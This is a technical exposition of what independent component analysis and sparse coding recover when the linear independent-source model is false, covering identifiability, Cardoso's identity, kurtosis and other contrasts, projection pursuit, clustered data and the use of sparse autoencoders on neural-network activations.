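# What ICA and Sparse Coding Recover When the Linear Independent-Source Model Is False

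## The linear independent-source model and the ways it can be false

Independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse coding split multivariate data into parts. Each takes a table of measurements, such as the voltages at scalp electrodes, the pixels of small image patches or the activations inside a neural network, and returns a set of directions in the space of the data. People who use these methods tend to interpret the directions as things in the world, such as an eye blink, an edge at a certain angle or a concept that a language model represents. That interpretation relies on a statistical model in which hidden variables, called sources, add together linearly to make the data and are either independent of each other or only rarely active. Both algorithms return directions even when the data don't fit this model, and what the directions mean then depends on how the model fails.

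### Two sources and two sensors

The model is x = As, where the vector x holds the measured variables, the vector s holds the sources, and each column of the mixing matrix A gives the weight of one source in each measurement. The usual example is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the weights depend on its distance from each person.

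Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, work through a small numerical case. Two independent sources each vary uniformly between −√3 and √3, which gives them mean zero and variance one, and they mix as

x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂
x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂

The sources fill a square when plotted against each other, and the measurements fill a parallelogram whose edges run along the columns of A, (2, 2) and (3, 1). Knowing s₁ doesn't help predict s₂, but the measurements are dependent. For example, x₁ reaches its maximum of 5√3 only when both sources are at their maximum, so x₂ must then equal 3√3. The problem is to recover A and s from x alone. Here one could find the edges of the parallelogram by eye, but this method works only for uniform sources.

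Even when the model is true, x does not determine the scale, sign or order of the sources. Doubling a source while halving its column of A leaves x unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both or renumbering the sources and their columns together.

ICA assumes that the sources are non-Gaussian and mutually independent, so that their joint density is the product of their separate densities. In its basic form it also needs as many sources as measured variables. It returns an unmixing matrix W, and each recovered component is a fixed weighted sum of the measurements, y = Wx. Sparse coding assumes instead that only a few sources are active at a time, and it allows many more sources than measured variables. It returns a dictionary of vectors, called atoms, and a short list of coefficients for each data point. These coefficients are not a linear function of the data, because the choice of atoms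 changes from point to point.

### Centring, whitening and rotation

Most ICA algorithms first centre the data by subtracting the mean, then whiten it with a linear change of coordinates that gives every variable unit variance and removes all correlations. In the two-sensor example, the covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ, with variances 13 and 5 and covariance 7, so the correlation is about 0.87. Multiplying x by the inverse square root of that matrix gives white data z and turns the parallelogram back into a square, but a tilted one.

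After whitening, only a rotation remains to be found. If z is white and U is any rotation, the covariance of Uz is UUᵀ, which is the identity, so the rotated data are also white. Conversely, any linear map that keeps white data white is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Independent outputs of unit variance are uncorrelated, so the map that recovers them must be one of these rotations, all of which give outputs with the same means, variances and correlations. Whitening therefore reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, which in two dimensions is a reduction from four numbers to a single angle.

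*Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) uses a four-point dataset to show how much dependence can remain after whitening. The data take the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with equal probability. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so the data are already white apart from a common scale. But the coordinates are dependent, since x₁ = −1 forces x₂ = 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the points at the corners of a square, where each coordinate takes one of two values independently of the other. The covariance matrix can't be used to find this angle.

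If the sources are Gaussian, no statistic helps identify their directions. The density of white Gaussian data depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotating the data leaves their distribution unchanged. Every pair of perpendicular axes gives independent coordinates.

### The fourth-order cumulant and kurtosis

To choose an angle, an algorithm needs some statistic beyond the covariance. The simplest is the fourth-order cumulant. For a variable y with mean zero it is

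κ₄(y) = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])²

where E stands for the average. Excess kurtosis is this cumulant divided by the square of the variance, so for a variable of unit variance the two coincide and equal E[y⁴] − 3. A Gaussian has excess kurtosis zero.

The cumulant is convenient because it behaves simply under mixing. As Forré (2026) shows in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, for independent sources

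κ₄(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) = w₁⁴κ₄(s₁) + … + wₙ⁴κ₄(sₙ)

A uniform source has excess kurtosis −1.2. The sum of two independent uniform sources, each weighted by 1/√2 to keep the variance at one, has excess kurtosis −0.6, halfway to the Gaussian value of zero.

When the variables are dependent, cross terms appear in the sum. For two uncorrelated variables with mean zero and unit variance, the cross term that matters most often is the cross-cumulant E[y₁²y₂²] − 1, which has weight 6w₁²w₂². Terms in y₁³y₂ and y₁y₂³ also appear, but they vanish in symmetric examples. The four-point data, rescaled to unit variance, have excess kurtosis −1 along each original axis and a cross-cumulant of −1. Along the 45-degree line, the excess kurtosis is therefore −1/4 − 1/4 − 6/4 = −2. This is the lowest possible value, and only a variable with two equally likely values attains it. An algorithm searching for the angle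 with the largest absolute kurtosis would therefore correctly choose the 45-degree line.

| Distribution | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Two equally likely values | −2 |
| Uniform | −1.2 |
| Gaussian | 0 |
| Zero two thirds of the time, otherwise +a or −a | 0 |
| Laplace (a sharp peak with exponential tails) | 3 |
| Zero 98% of the time, otherwise +a or −a | 47 |

The fourth row shows that a variable can have zero kurtosis and be nothing like a Gaussian, which Forré also warns about. A source that is zero nearly all the time, as in the last row, is extremely non-Gaussian, so ICA and sparse coding will often search for the same directions. But sparsity is only one way of being non-Gaussian, as Cardoso (2022) points out in *Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry*. ICA can also separate the uniform sources in the two-microphone example, which are not sparse.

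### Comon's theorem

Pierre Comon proved the central guarantee for ICA in 1994. Suppose that x = As, where A is square and invertible, the sources are independent, none of them is constant and at most one is Gaussian. Then any other invertible mixture of independent sources that gives x has the same sources and the same mixing-matrix columns, up to order, sign and scale. Fixing the variance of each source at one leaves only order and sign undetermined. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) states the condition as an if-and-only-if. It is necessary because two Gaussian sources can be rotated into a different independent pair that fits the data equally well.

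Wang and Seigal's own results concern the case with more sources than measurements. The mixing matrix A may still be identifiable in this case, meaning that the distribution of the data determines it up to the usual ambiguities. With ten measured variables, a generic A is identifiable for up to 45 sources, one of which may be Gaussian. But knowing A exactly is not enough to recover the source values s, because a matrix with more columns than rows has no left inverse. Recovering s requires a further assumption, which in sparse coding is sparsity.

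Comon's theorem is about uniqueness. It assumes that some A and some independent s generated the data, and it can't be used to show that a particular dataset meets that assumption.

### The sparse-coding objective and the sparse autoencoder

Sparse coding allows for some error, x ≈ Ds, with a dictionary D in the place of A. Given data points x₁, …, x_N, it looks for the dictionary and the codes s₁, …, s_N that minimise

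Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Dsᵢ‖² + λ‖sᵢ‖₁ )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, weighted by λ. Every atom must have unit length, since otherwise the algorithm could reduce the penalty by using long atoms and tiny coefficients. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes the usual optimisation as alternating between solving for the coefficients with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the coefficients fixed.

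Solving for a code means running an optimisation for every data point. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this by learning an encoder, a formula that predicts the code in one pass:

s = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)
x̂ = W_d s + b_d

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and the columns of W_d are the atoms. The training objective has the same form as before. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists two popular ways to make the codes sparse: a ReLU with the λ penalty, and a "TopK" rule that keeps exactly k coefficients active for each input.

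O'Neill and colleagues proved, under standard conditions on the dictionary, that even when the linear model is true, an encoder of this form cannot find the best code for every input if the sources outnumber the dimensions of the data and two or more can be active together. This is because Wₑx has no more dimensions than x. So a wrong code from an SAE is not, on its own, evidence against the linear model.

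The sparsity penalty brings back the assumption of independence, even though "few active at once" sounds like a weaker one. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) adopt a Bayesian reading of the objective from Lubana and colleagues. With Gaussian noise, minimising the objective over the codes is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under a prior proportional to exp(−λ‖s‖₁), up to constants. That prior is a product with one factor exp(−λ|sⱼ|) for each source, which is the density of independent Laplace variables. The penalty on a pair of active atoms is therefore the same whether the two nearly always fire together or hardly ever do.

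### When no setting of the parameters is right

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. As the data accumulate, the estimates still normally converge to the pseudo-true solution, the parameter value that optimises the method's objective on the true distribution. For maximum likelihood, this value gives the member of the model family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions) from the truth. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) treats the pseudo-true solution as the actual target of the fit.

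*Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) gives a one-parameter example of fitting a false model. When an exponential distribution is fitted to positive data of some other shape, the estimated rate converges to one divided by the mean. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the rate converges to 1. The fitted curve has the correct mean, but it puts about 14% of its probability above 2, where no data fall.

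A pseudo-true value may not be the quantity anyone wanted. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) quotes the econometrician Halbert White, who wrote in 1982 that such a limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". The paper considers a linear setting in which the researcher has more equations than unknowns and chooses weights for trading off the errors. Every choice of weights leads to the same answer if the model is true, but the answer depends partly on the weights if the model is false. We should expect something similar in ICA, where the analyst chooses a measure of non-Gaussianity, and in sparse coding, where the analyst chooses λ and the number of atoms.

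Cardoso shows that when ICA is fitted by maximum likelihood with the source distributions left free, the pseudo-true solution is the linear map whose outputs have the least mutual information, which is the divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their marginal distributions. This minimum is zero when the model is true, but some dependence remains among the outputs when it is false.

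### A false model is the ordinary case

Cardoso explains that an invertible linear map can make the components of non-Gaussian data x independent if and only if x = As, where A is invertible and the components of s are independent. Most non-Gaussian distributions don't have this form, so such a map usually doesn't exist.

Data spread evenly over a triangle have no independent linear coordinates. Two independent variables that each range over an interval fill a rectangle. A linear map can turn a parallelogram into a rectangle, as ICA does in the two-microphone example, but it can only turn a triangle into another triangle. More generally, a density for n variables is a function of n arguments, while the ICA model builds its density from only n functions of one argument and the n² entries of A. We should expect the model to be false to some degree unless there is a physical reason for its special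 form, such as separate speakers whose sound waves add in the air.

Three kinds of failure need separate treatment.

- The sources may depend on each other: two people in conversation take turns, so one voice is loud mostly when the other is quiet.
- The mixing may be nonlinear: an overloaded microphone records two simultaneous shouts as less than their sum.
- The features may vary continuously along a curve or surface: as an edge in an image patch turns through a full 360 degrees, the pixel values trace a closed loop, and no single direction corresponds to "the edge".

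These failures differ in what there is to recover. When speakers take turns, the positions of the microphones still determine a true A, and one can ask whether the pseudo-true solution equals it. It often comes close. Hyvärinen reports that ICA can estimate a decomposition quite well even when the components are far from independent, and he regards tests of independence as not very relevant in practice. When a microphone is overloaded, the voices are real but no matrix describes exactly how they combine. The turning edge is described by one continuous angle, whereas the model has a finite list of sources, and it is not obvious what the right set of atoms would be.

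### Reading features out of neural networks

Sparse autoencoders have made these questions a practical concern. O'Neill and colleagues recount that by 2024 researchers had trained them on activations from GPT-2, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the Gemma 2 models. An autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million atoms. Researchers hope that atoms correspond to things the network represents, so that people can label them and perhaps use them to detect deception or dangerous content.

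If the linear independent-source model held for activations, a theorem would support that hope. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) applies Comon's result to network embeddings. If an embedding is a full-rank linear mixture of independent concepts, at most one of them Gaussian, then any linear map that makes the outputs independent recovers the concepts, up to order and scale. But nobody designed activations to meet those conditions, and they violate at least one assumption of the standard SAE objective, which treats the codes of different image patches as independent. Mencattini and colleagues examined DINOv2, a vision model that processes an image as a grid of patches, and found that neighbouring patches explained more of a patch's activation than the same number of patches picked at random from the same image.

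Spatial dependence between patches is dependence between data points, not between the sources within one point, and it need not move the optimum. Forré notes the same for ICA on audio, where dependence between successive samples affects how fast the estimates converge but not where they converge to, provided the signal is stationary and ergodic. However, the patch-by-patch objective does not favour an atom that covers a whole object over several that cover scattered pieces of it. In practice, Mencattini and colleagues found single concepts split across several atoms and holes in the activation maps. When they added a spatial term to the objective, recovery of the true concepts improved in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. They had built spatial dependence into those data, so the comparison favours their method, and for DINOv2 there is no known dictionary to check the atoms against.

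## What ICA maximises in any data: non-Gaussian projections

When no linear map makes the components of a dataset independent, maximum-likelihood ICA with free source distributions converges to the map whose outputs have the least mutual information. The signal-processing researcher Jean-François Cardoso showed that, apart from a correction for correlation, these outputs are also the ones whose individual distributions are furthest from Gaussian. This holds for any data with a density and finite variances, so ICA's output has a meaning even when there are no sources.

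### Cardoso's identity

Let Y be a vector of n outputs with mean zero. The identity relates four Kullback–Leibler divergences:

- I(Y) is the mutual information, the divergence from the joint distribution to the product of the marginals.
- G(Y), the joint non-Gaussianity, is the divergence from Y to the Gaussian with the same covariance.
- G(Yᵢ) is the non-Gaussianity of a single output.
- C(Y), the correlation, is the divergence from the Gaussian with Y's covariance to the Gaussian with the same variances and no correlations. For two outputs with correlation r it equals −½ log(1 − r²).

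Cardoso (2003), in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, showed that

I(Y) + G(Y₁) + … + G(Yₙ) = C(Y) + G(Y)

To prove this, write p for the joint density of Y and pᵢ for its marginals, and write g for the Gaussian density with the same covariance and gᵢ for the marginals of g. Both sides of the identity equal the average of log p/(g₁…gₙ), which is the divergence from Y to an approximation that is both Gaussian and independent. Inserting the product p₁…pₙ splits this average into

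E[log p/(p₁…pₙ)] + E[log p₁/g₁] + … + E[log pₙ/gₙ]

which is the left-hand side. Inserting g instead splits it into

E[log p/g] + E[log g/(g₁…gₙ)]

The first term is G(Y). The second term contains the logarithm of a ratio of two Gaussian densities. This logarithm is quadratic in Y, so its average depends only on the covariance of Y. The average is therefore the same as if Y were Gaussian, and it equals C(Y).

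An invertible linear map B does not change the joint non-Gaussianity. It sends Y to BY and sends the Gaussian approximation of Y to the Gaussian approximation of BY, and the divergence between two distributions stays the same when one applies the same invertible map to both. So G(Y) is a constant of the data. As Cardoso concludes, making the outputs as independent as possible amounts to making them as uncorrelated and as non-Gaussian as possible. On whitened data only rotations remain and C(Y) is zero, which leaves

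I(Y) = G(Y) − G(Y₁) − … − G(Yₙ)

The total G(Y) is fixed. Each rotation splits it into non-Gaussianity of the separate outputs and dependence between them.

In the two-microphone example, each uniform source has a non-Gaussianity of 0.177 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), so the pair has a total of 0.353. At the correct angle, the outputs' marginal distributions account for all of this total, and the mutual information is zero. At 45 degrees from that angle, each output has a triangular density with a non-Gaussianity of 0.023, and the remaining 0.307 nats are mutual information.

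Data spread evenly over a triangle have no independent coordinates, but the same calculation applies. An equilateral triangle is already white apart from scale, and its joint non-Gaussianity is 0.497 nats. Every projection has a triangular density, whose entropy depends only on its width. The best pair of perpendicular axes runs along an altitude, where the non-Gaussianity is 0.167 nats, and along the side perpendicular to it, where it is 0.023. This leaves 0.307 nats of mutual information, exactly as much as the uniform sources have at their worst angle. The triangle has three altitudes, so ICA has three equally good solutions, and an algorithm will return one of them without indicating that the others exist.

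### The weight on decorrelation

An algorithm that whitens the data first forces the correlation term C(Y) to be zero. Cardoso describes this as putting infinite weight on decorrelation, whereas mutual information weights correlation and non-Gaussianity equally. Decorrelation and independence don't conflict when the linear independent-source model is true, because independent sources are uncorrelated, but when the model is false, the constraint can determine which solution the algorithm finds.

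If the triangle has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (t, 1), changing t slides the top corner sideways, which is a linear transformation of the data. The mutual information of the two coordinates is 0.307 nats for every t between 0 and 1, so minimising it leaves a continuous family of solutions. At t = 0 the coordinates have a correlation of −½, which adds 0.144 nats to C(Y), but the marginals are more non-Gaussian by exactly the same amount. Whitening selects t = ½ because the coordinates are uncorrelated only there, although nothing about the triangle itself favours that value.

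### Contrasts in place of non-Gaussianity

Calculating G(Yᵢ) exactly requires an estimate of the density of Yᵢ at every angle the algorithm tries. Most algorithms use a contrast instead, a simpler function of the projection that is meant to increase with non-Gaussianity. For a distribution close to Gaussian, a standard approximation is

G(y) ≈ (skewness)²/12 + (excess kurtosis)²/48

where the skewness is the third moment of the standardised variable. Away from the Gaussian this can be badly wrong. It gives 0.030 nats for a uniform variable, whose true value is 0.177, and 0.188 for a Laplace variable, whose true value is 0.072. So kurtosis ranks the Laplace variable as far more non-Gaussian than the uniform one, and the exact measure ranks them the other way round.

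*New Approximations of Differential Entropy for Independent Component Analysis and Projection Pursuit* (Hyvärinen, 1997) gives two objections to kurtosis. In a finite sample, a few extreme observations, possibly errors, can determine its value, and even with unlimited data it mainly measures the tails of a distribution and is largely unaffected by structure near the centre. The paper proposes averaging functions that grow more slowly than y⁴, such as |y| or exp(−y²/2), and comparing the average with its value for a Gaussian. An odd function, y·exp(−y²/2), measures asymmetry. In tests on Gaussian mixtures and a family of symmetric densities, the resulting entropy approximations were much closer to the true values than the cumulant-based ones, especially for sparse densities. The log-cosh contrast is a smooth version of |y|.

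Under the linear independent-source model, analysts who use different contrasts are looking for the same directions, but they may find the sources in a different order or with different precision. The addition rule for the fourth-order cumulant implies that no unit-variance mixture of independent sources has a larger absolute kurtosis than the most extreme source, and that every source with non-zero kurtosis is a local maximum of absolute kurtosis. Other smooth contrasts also have a stationary point at each source, although it may be a minimum. When the model is false, changing the contrast can move the stationary points.

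The likelihood makes this precise. Suppose that the analyst assumes a source density q and writes ψ = −q′/q for its score function. Adding a small multiple ε of output Yⱼ to output Yᵢ changes the average log-likelihood by −εE[ψ(Yᵢ)Yⱼ], to first order. At an optimum no such change can help, so

E[ψ(Yᵢ)Yⱼ] = 0 for all i ≠ j

If the outputs are independent with mean zero, E[ψ(Yᵢ)Yⱼ] factorises into E[ψ(Yᵢ)]E[Yⱼ], which is zero for every ψ. The true sources therefore satisfy the condition however wrong the assumed density is. If the outputs are dependent, a pair that satisfies the condition for one ψ will usually violate it for another, so the answer depends on the assumed density.

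### A wrongly guessed source density

A stationary point may be a minimum of the likelihood. Infomax, the algorithm that made ICA popular in neuroscience, uses ψ = tanh, which corresponds to a density proportional to 1/cosh(y). This density has heavier tails than a Gaussian. On whitened data, a pair of true sources is a local maximum of the assumed likelihood only if the quantity

E[ψ′(s)] − E[sψ(s)]

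has a positive sum over the two. For a Gaussian source the quantity is zero whatever ψ is. With tanh it is about +0.15 for a Laplace source and about −0.13 for a uniform one. So with two Laplace sources Infomax works, even though the assumed density isn't exactly Laplace. With the two uniform sources in the microphone example, the likelihood is lowest at the correct rotation and highest at 45 degrees from it, where each output is an equal mixture of the two voices. Cardoso's summary is that the guess must be "not too wrong", and that data with both heavy-tailed and light-tailed sources call for an algorithm that adapts its densities.

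When the model is false, a fixed density also affects what the fit converges to. Cardoso shows that the algorithm then minimises the mutual information between the outputs, I(Y), plus the sum of the divergences between each output's distribution and the assumed density. The solution may therefore have more dependent outputs if their distributions are closer to the assumed density. If that density is sparse, the solution will tend towards directions with sparse projections, whether or not they give the least dependent outputs.

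### Projection pursuit

Statisticians were searching for unusual projections well before ICA existed. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) traces the idea to Joseph Kruskal's work around 1970 and the method to a 1974 paper by Jerome Friedman and John Tukey, who called it projection pursuit. The analyst chooses an index that scores projections, finds the direction with the highest score, removes that component from the data and repeats the search. Friedman and Tukey's index was high for projections that were spread out overall but locally clumped.

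The search was automated for practical reasons. An encyclopedia article titled *Projection Pursuit* notes that even the 45 pairwise scatterplots of a ten-dimensional dataset are more than most people have the patience to inspect, and obvious structure may appear in none of them. Huber (1985), in a survey also called *Projection Pursuit*, showed that the framework covers a wide range of methods, including principal component analysis, which uses variance as the index. Virta, Nordhausen and Oja (2016), in *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components*, credit Huber with heuristic arguments that the most interesting projections are the non-Gaussian ones.

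Hyvärinen notes that ICA and projection pursuit share the basic objective of finding directions of minimal entropy at constant variance. A Gaussian has the highest entropy for its variance, so low entropy means high non-Gaussianity. Apart from its contrast function, an ICA algorithm that works on whitened data is therefore a projection pursuit that returns a full set of perpendicular directions. The two methods differ in how the directions are interpreted. In projection pursuit, a direction is a view of the data that may be worth looking at, and it need not correspond to a source.

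Non-Gaussian projections deserve special attention because most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions, as Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*. A fixed data point at distance r from the centre, projected onto a random direction in d dimensions, gives a value that is approximately Gaussian with variance r²/d. If all points are at about the same distance and most pairs are nearly perpendicular, the projected values behave like independent draws from one Gaussian, so their histogram is approximately Gaussian. This argument does not require the coordinates to be independent. When the coordinates are 100 independent Laplace sources, the projection that weights them equally has an excess kurtosis of 0.03, compared with 3 for each source.

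*On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) describes a more general result, in which most projections look like a mixture of centred Gaussians with different variances. This happens when the points lie at different distances from the centre, as they do when the sources share a fluctuating scale. If the squared distance is half the average for half the points and 1.5 times the average for the rest, a typical direction has an excess kurtosis of 0.75. In such data, moderate positive kurtosis is typical of a random direction, so it doesn't distinguish any particular one.

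### Two Gaussian clusters

Clustered data are a useful test because nobody would naturally describe them as a sum of sources. Suppose that the data form two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance, containing shares p and 1 − p of the points. Let Δ be the gap between the cluster means along some direction and v the variance within each cluster along it. The variance between clusters is p(1 − p)Δ², and ρ is the fraction of the total variance that it makes up:

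ρ = p(1 − p)Δ² / (v + p(1 − p)Δ²)

Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, give the excess kurtosis of a general mixture of two Gaussians. With equal variances their formula reduces to

excess kurtosis = ρ² (1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

The second factor depends only on the sizes of the clusters. The direction affects the kurtosis only through ρ, so the kurtosis is furthest from zero where ρ is largest. That direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, so ICA finds without labels the direction that a statistician would compute from labelled data to separate the two clusters.

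After whitening, the discriminant is the line through the two cluster means. Both clusters have the same Gaussian distribution in every direction perpendicular to it, so the perpendicular coordinates are Gaussian and independent of the position along the discriminant. The data therefore satisfy the linear independent-source model exactly, with one non-Gaussian source and the rest Gaussian. Comon's theorem allows at most one Gaussian source, so it covers only the two-dimensional case. Virta and colleagues show that in more dimensions the non-Gaussian columns of the mixing matrix remain identifiable, and only the Gaussian ones can rotate among themselves. *How Many Separable Sources?* (2015) warns that random fluctuations determine how ordinary ICA divides the Gaussian part of such data into "sources".

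Even a perfect fit of the ICA model does not show that separate causes added together to produce the data. The non-Gaussian source here is cluster membership plus within-cluster noise.

The contrast still determines whether an algorithm finds the discriminant. The table lists the kurtosis and skewness along the discriminant for very tight clusters, where ρ is close to 1. It also lists the kurtosis when the cluster means are four within-cluster standard deviations apart.

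| Share of the smaller cluster | Excess kurtosis, tight clusters | Absolute skewness, tight clusters | Excess kurtosis, means 4 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2 | 0 | −1.28 |
| 0.30 | −1.24 | 0.87 | −0.74 |
| 0.211 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 9.9 | 1.8 |

With equal clusters, an algorithm that only looks for high positive kurtosis will miss the discriminant, because every other direction has higher kurtosis. With a 5% cluster, the discriminant has positive kurtosis, so a search for the lowest kurtosis ends at a Gaussian direction instead, as Grozavescu and Girolami note. Maximising squared kurtosis solves both problems but fails at p ≈ 0.211, where the kurtosis is zero in every direction even though the clusters are plainly separate. Maximising squared skewness finds the discriminant in that case but not when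 the clusters are equal. Virta and colleagues therefore maximise a weighted sum of squared skewness and squared kurtosis, which would find the discriminant for any p.

The lower rows also show that a rare subgroup produces the same high kurtosis as a sparse source. When we find a high-kurtosis direction in language-model activations, we therefore can't tell from kurtosis alone whether it reflects a feature that is occasionally added to the data or a small set of inputs that is different as a whole.

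### Three clusters at the corners of a triangle

With three clusters the ICA model is no longer true. Suppose that the clusters are equally large, have the same round Gaussian shape and are centred on the corners of an equilateral triangle. All structure lies in the plane of the triangle. Let α be the angle between a direction in this plane and the line from the centre to one of the corners. The projected centres are proportional to cos α, cos(α − 120°) and cos(α + 120°). Averaging their powers gives

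excess kurtosis = −1.5ρ²
skewness = (ρ^1.5/√2) cos 3α

where ρ, the between-cluster share of the variance, is now the same in every direction of the plane. The kurtosis doesn't depend on α at all. An algorithm that maximises squared kurtosis will find the plane, since the kurtosis outside it is closer to zero, but with unlimited data it has no basis for choosing directions within the plane. On a finite sample it will return whatever the sampling noise favours. Grozavescu and Girolami make the same caveat about minimum-kurtosis searches, where the best direction need not be unique with more than two clusters.

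Skewness does depend on the angle. It is highest in the three directions that point at the corners, 120 degrees apart. An algorithm that extracts one direction at a time by maximising squared skewness will first return one of these, depending on where it starts, and then the perpendicular direction, where the skewness is zero. It can't return a second corner direction because no two of them are perpendicular. If the algorithm instead maximises the sum of the squared skewness over both outputs, every angle gives the same result, because the sum is proportional to cos² 3α + sin² 3α, which is always 1.

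The log-cosh contrast behaves much like kurtosis here. For very tight clusters, its average varies only between 0.410 and 0.414 across directions in the plane, compared with 0.375 for a Gaussian. Minimising exact mutual information gives three equally good solutions, as it does for the uniform triangle. Each solution consists of the directions of an altitude and the side perpendicular to it. For tight clusters, the two outputs still share about 0.64 nats of information.

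Analysts using different contrasts could therefore report quite different axes for the same data without making an error. The three corners are real, but two perpendicular axes can't represent them symmetrically. However, all these contrasts lead to the same plane.

### The non-Gaussian subspace

That agreement on the plane is an instance of a general result. *In Search of Non-Gaussian Components of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Blanchard, Kawanabe and colleagues, 2006) assumes that the data consist of a signal confined to a low-dimensional subspace plus independent Gaussian noise. The noise may be as large as the signal, and the components of the signal may depend on each other in any way. The data then determine a non-Gaussian subspace, and everything outside it is Gaussian noise that carries no information about the signal. The paper calls the search for this subspace non-Gaussian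 component analysis.

Their method depends on a property of whitened data z. Take any smooth function h and calculate the vector

β(h) = E[z h(z) − ∇h(z)]

where ∇h is the gradient of h. This vector always lies in the non-Gaussian subspace. For a Gaussian coordinate v that is independent of everything else, integration by parts gives E[v h(z)] = E[∂h/∂v], so the two terms cancel and β(h) has no component along v. Different functions h give different vectors, and together these can span the subspace. Blanchard and colleagues calculate many of them, discard the short ones, which are mostly estimation error, and apply principal component analysis to the rest. For n samples the error shrinks at a rate of √(log n / n).

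This result also applies to FastICA, a widely used ICA algorithm. Blanchard and colleagues found that each FastICA step updates the current direction w by calculating β(h), where h(z) = f(w·z) and f is the derivative of the contrast function. With unlimited data, a single step therefore gives a direction in the non-Gaussian subspace for any f that makes β(h) non-zero, even if nothing inside that subspace is independent. The direction FastICA then settles on within the subspace depends on f.

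Recovery is harder with finite samples. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Blanchard, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2005) tested two versions of FastICA on simulated data with eight Gaussian and two non-Gaussian dimensions. It used 100 samples of 1,000 points for each type of data and measured only how well each method recovered the two-dimensional non-Gaussian subspace.

- When the two non-Gaussian components had a joint heavy-tailed density, proportional to exp(−‖x‖), the tanh version did better than the cubic version, which corresponds to kurtosis.
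- When the components were spread evenly on the unit circle, the cubic version was better on most samples but failed badly on about 25% of them.
- When one component was heavy-tailed and the other was light-tailed and dependent on it, neither version did well. Non-Gaussian component analysis, which combines thousands of functions, had a significantly lower error than both.

The method was also applied to 12-dimensional data from a simulation of oil flow, which contains three known classes. Without using the class labels, it separated the classes more clearly than principal component analysis, FastICA with tanh or Isomap, a nonlinear method. The final two-dimensional view of each result was chosen by eye, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the simulations.

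The guarantee requires the user to supply the dimension of the subspace or estimate it separately. The method also gives no preferred axes within the subspace. Virta and colleagues note that this model defines the signal and noise subspaces but not the individual components. If no direction is exactly Gaussian, the non-Gaussian subspace is the whole space and the guarantee holds trivially.

### Invariant coordinate selection

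For clusters there is a guarantee that doesn't need Gaussian directions. In 2009 the statisticians David Tyler, Frank Critchley, Lutz Dümbgen and Hannu Oja published a method called invariant coordinate selection, which compares two different measures of the spread of the data. A common choice is the ordinary covariance matrix and a version that gives more weight to distant points. After whitening with the covariance, the second matrix is

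M = E[‖z‖² z zᵀ]

and the method returns its eigenvectors. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, M is (d + 2) times the identity, so every direction has the eigenvalue d + 2.

For two Gaussian clusters with equal covariance, the eigenvalue is d + 2 plus the excess kurtosis along the discriminant, and d + 2 in every perpendicular direction. The method therefore recovers the discriminant unless p ≈ 0.211, where the excess kurtosis is zero and a different pair of spread measures is needed. For the three clusters on a triangle, the plane has a double eigenvalue of d + 2 − 2ρ². This shows that any two perpendicular axes in the plane are equally valid, which ICA algorithms don't normally report.

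Tyler and colleagues proved a more general version for mixtures of elliptical clusters, which have ellipsoidal contours but can have heavier or lighter tails than a Gaussian. The theorem assumes that every cluster's covariance has the same shape. If the relevant eigenvalues differ from the rest, some subset of the coordinates found by invariant coordinate selection spans Fisher's discriminant subspace, which contains all the differences between cluster means once the within-cluster covariance has been made spherical. When the clusters have heavy tails, no direction is Gaussian, so non-Gaussian component analysis has no Gaussian directions to discard. Invariant coordinate selection still works because the directions that don't separate the clusters all have the same eigenvalue. Both methods recover only a subspace, so they don't identify individual clusters or causes.

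### Striking projections of pure noise

A sample with few points relative to its dimensions has non-Gaussian projections even if the true distribution has none. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) studies pure Gaussian noise as both the number of dimensions d and the number of points n grow. If d/n tends to zero, all projections look Gaussian. If d/n tends to a positive constant, some non-Gaussian shapes appear. If d/n tends to infinity, some projections approximate any given distribution. Changing the contrast doesn't help, but restricting the search to directions that involve only a few of the original variables does.

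In the extreme case, with at least n − 1 noise dimensions, one can solve a linear system for a direction along which the n centred points project to almost any chosen values. Grozavescu and Girolami use this to construct a direction along which half the points project to +c and half to −c. The sample kurtosis is then −2, the lowest possible value and a sign of two perfectly separate clusters, while the true kurtosis along that direction is zero.

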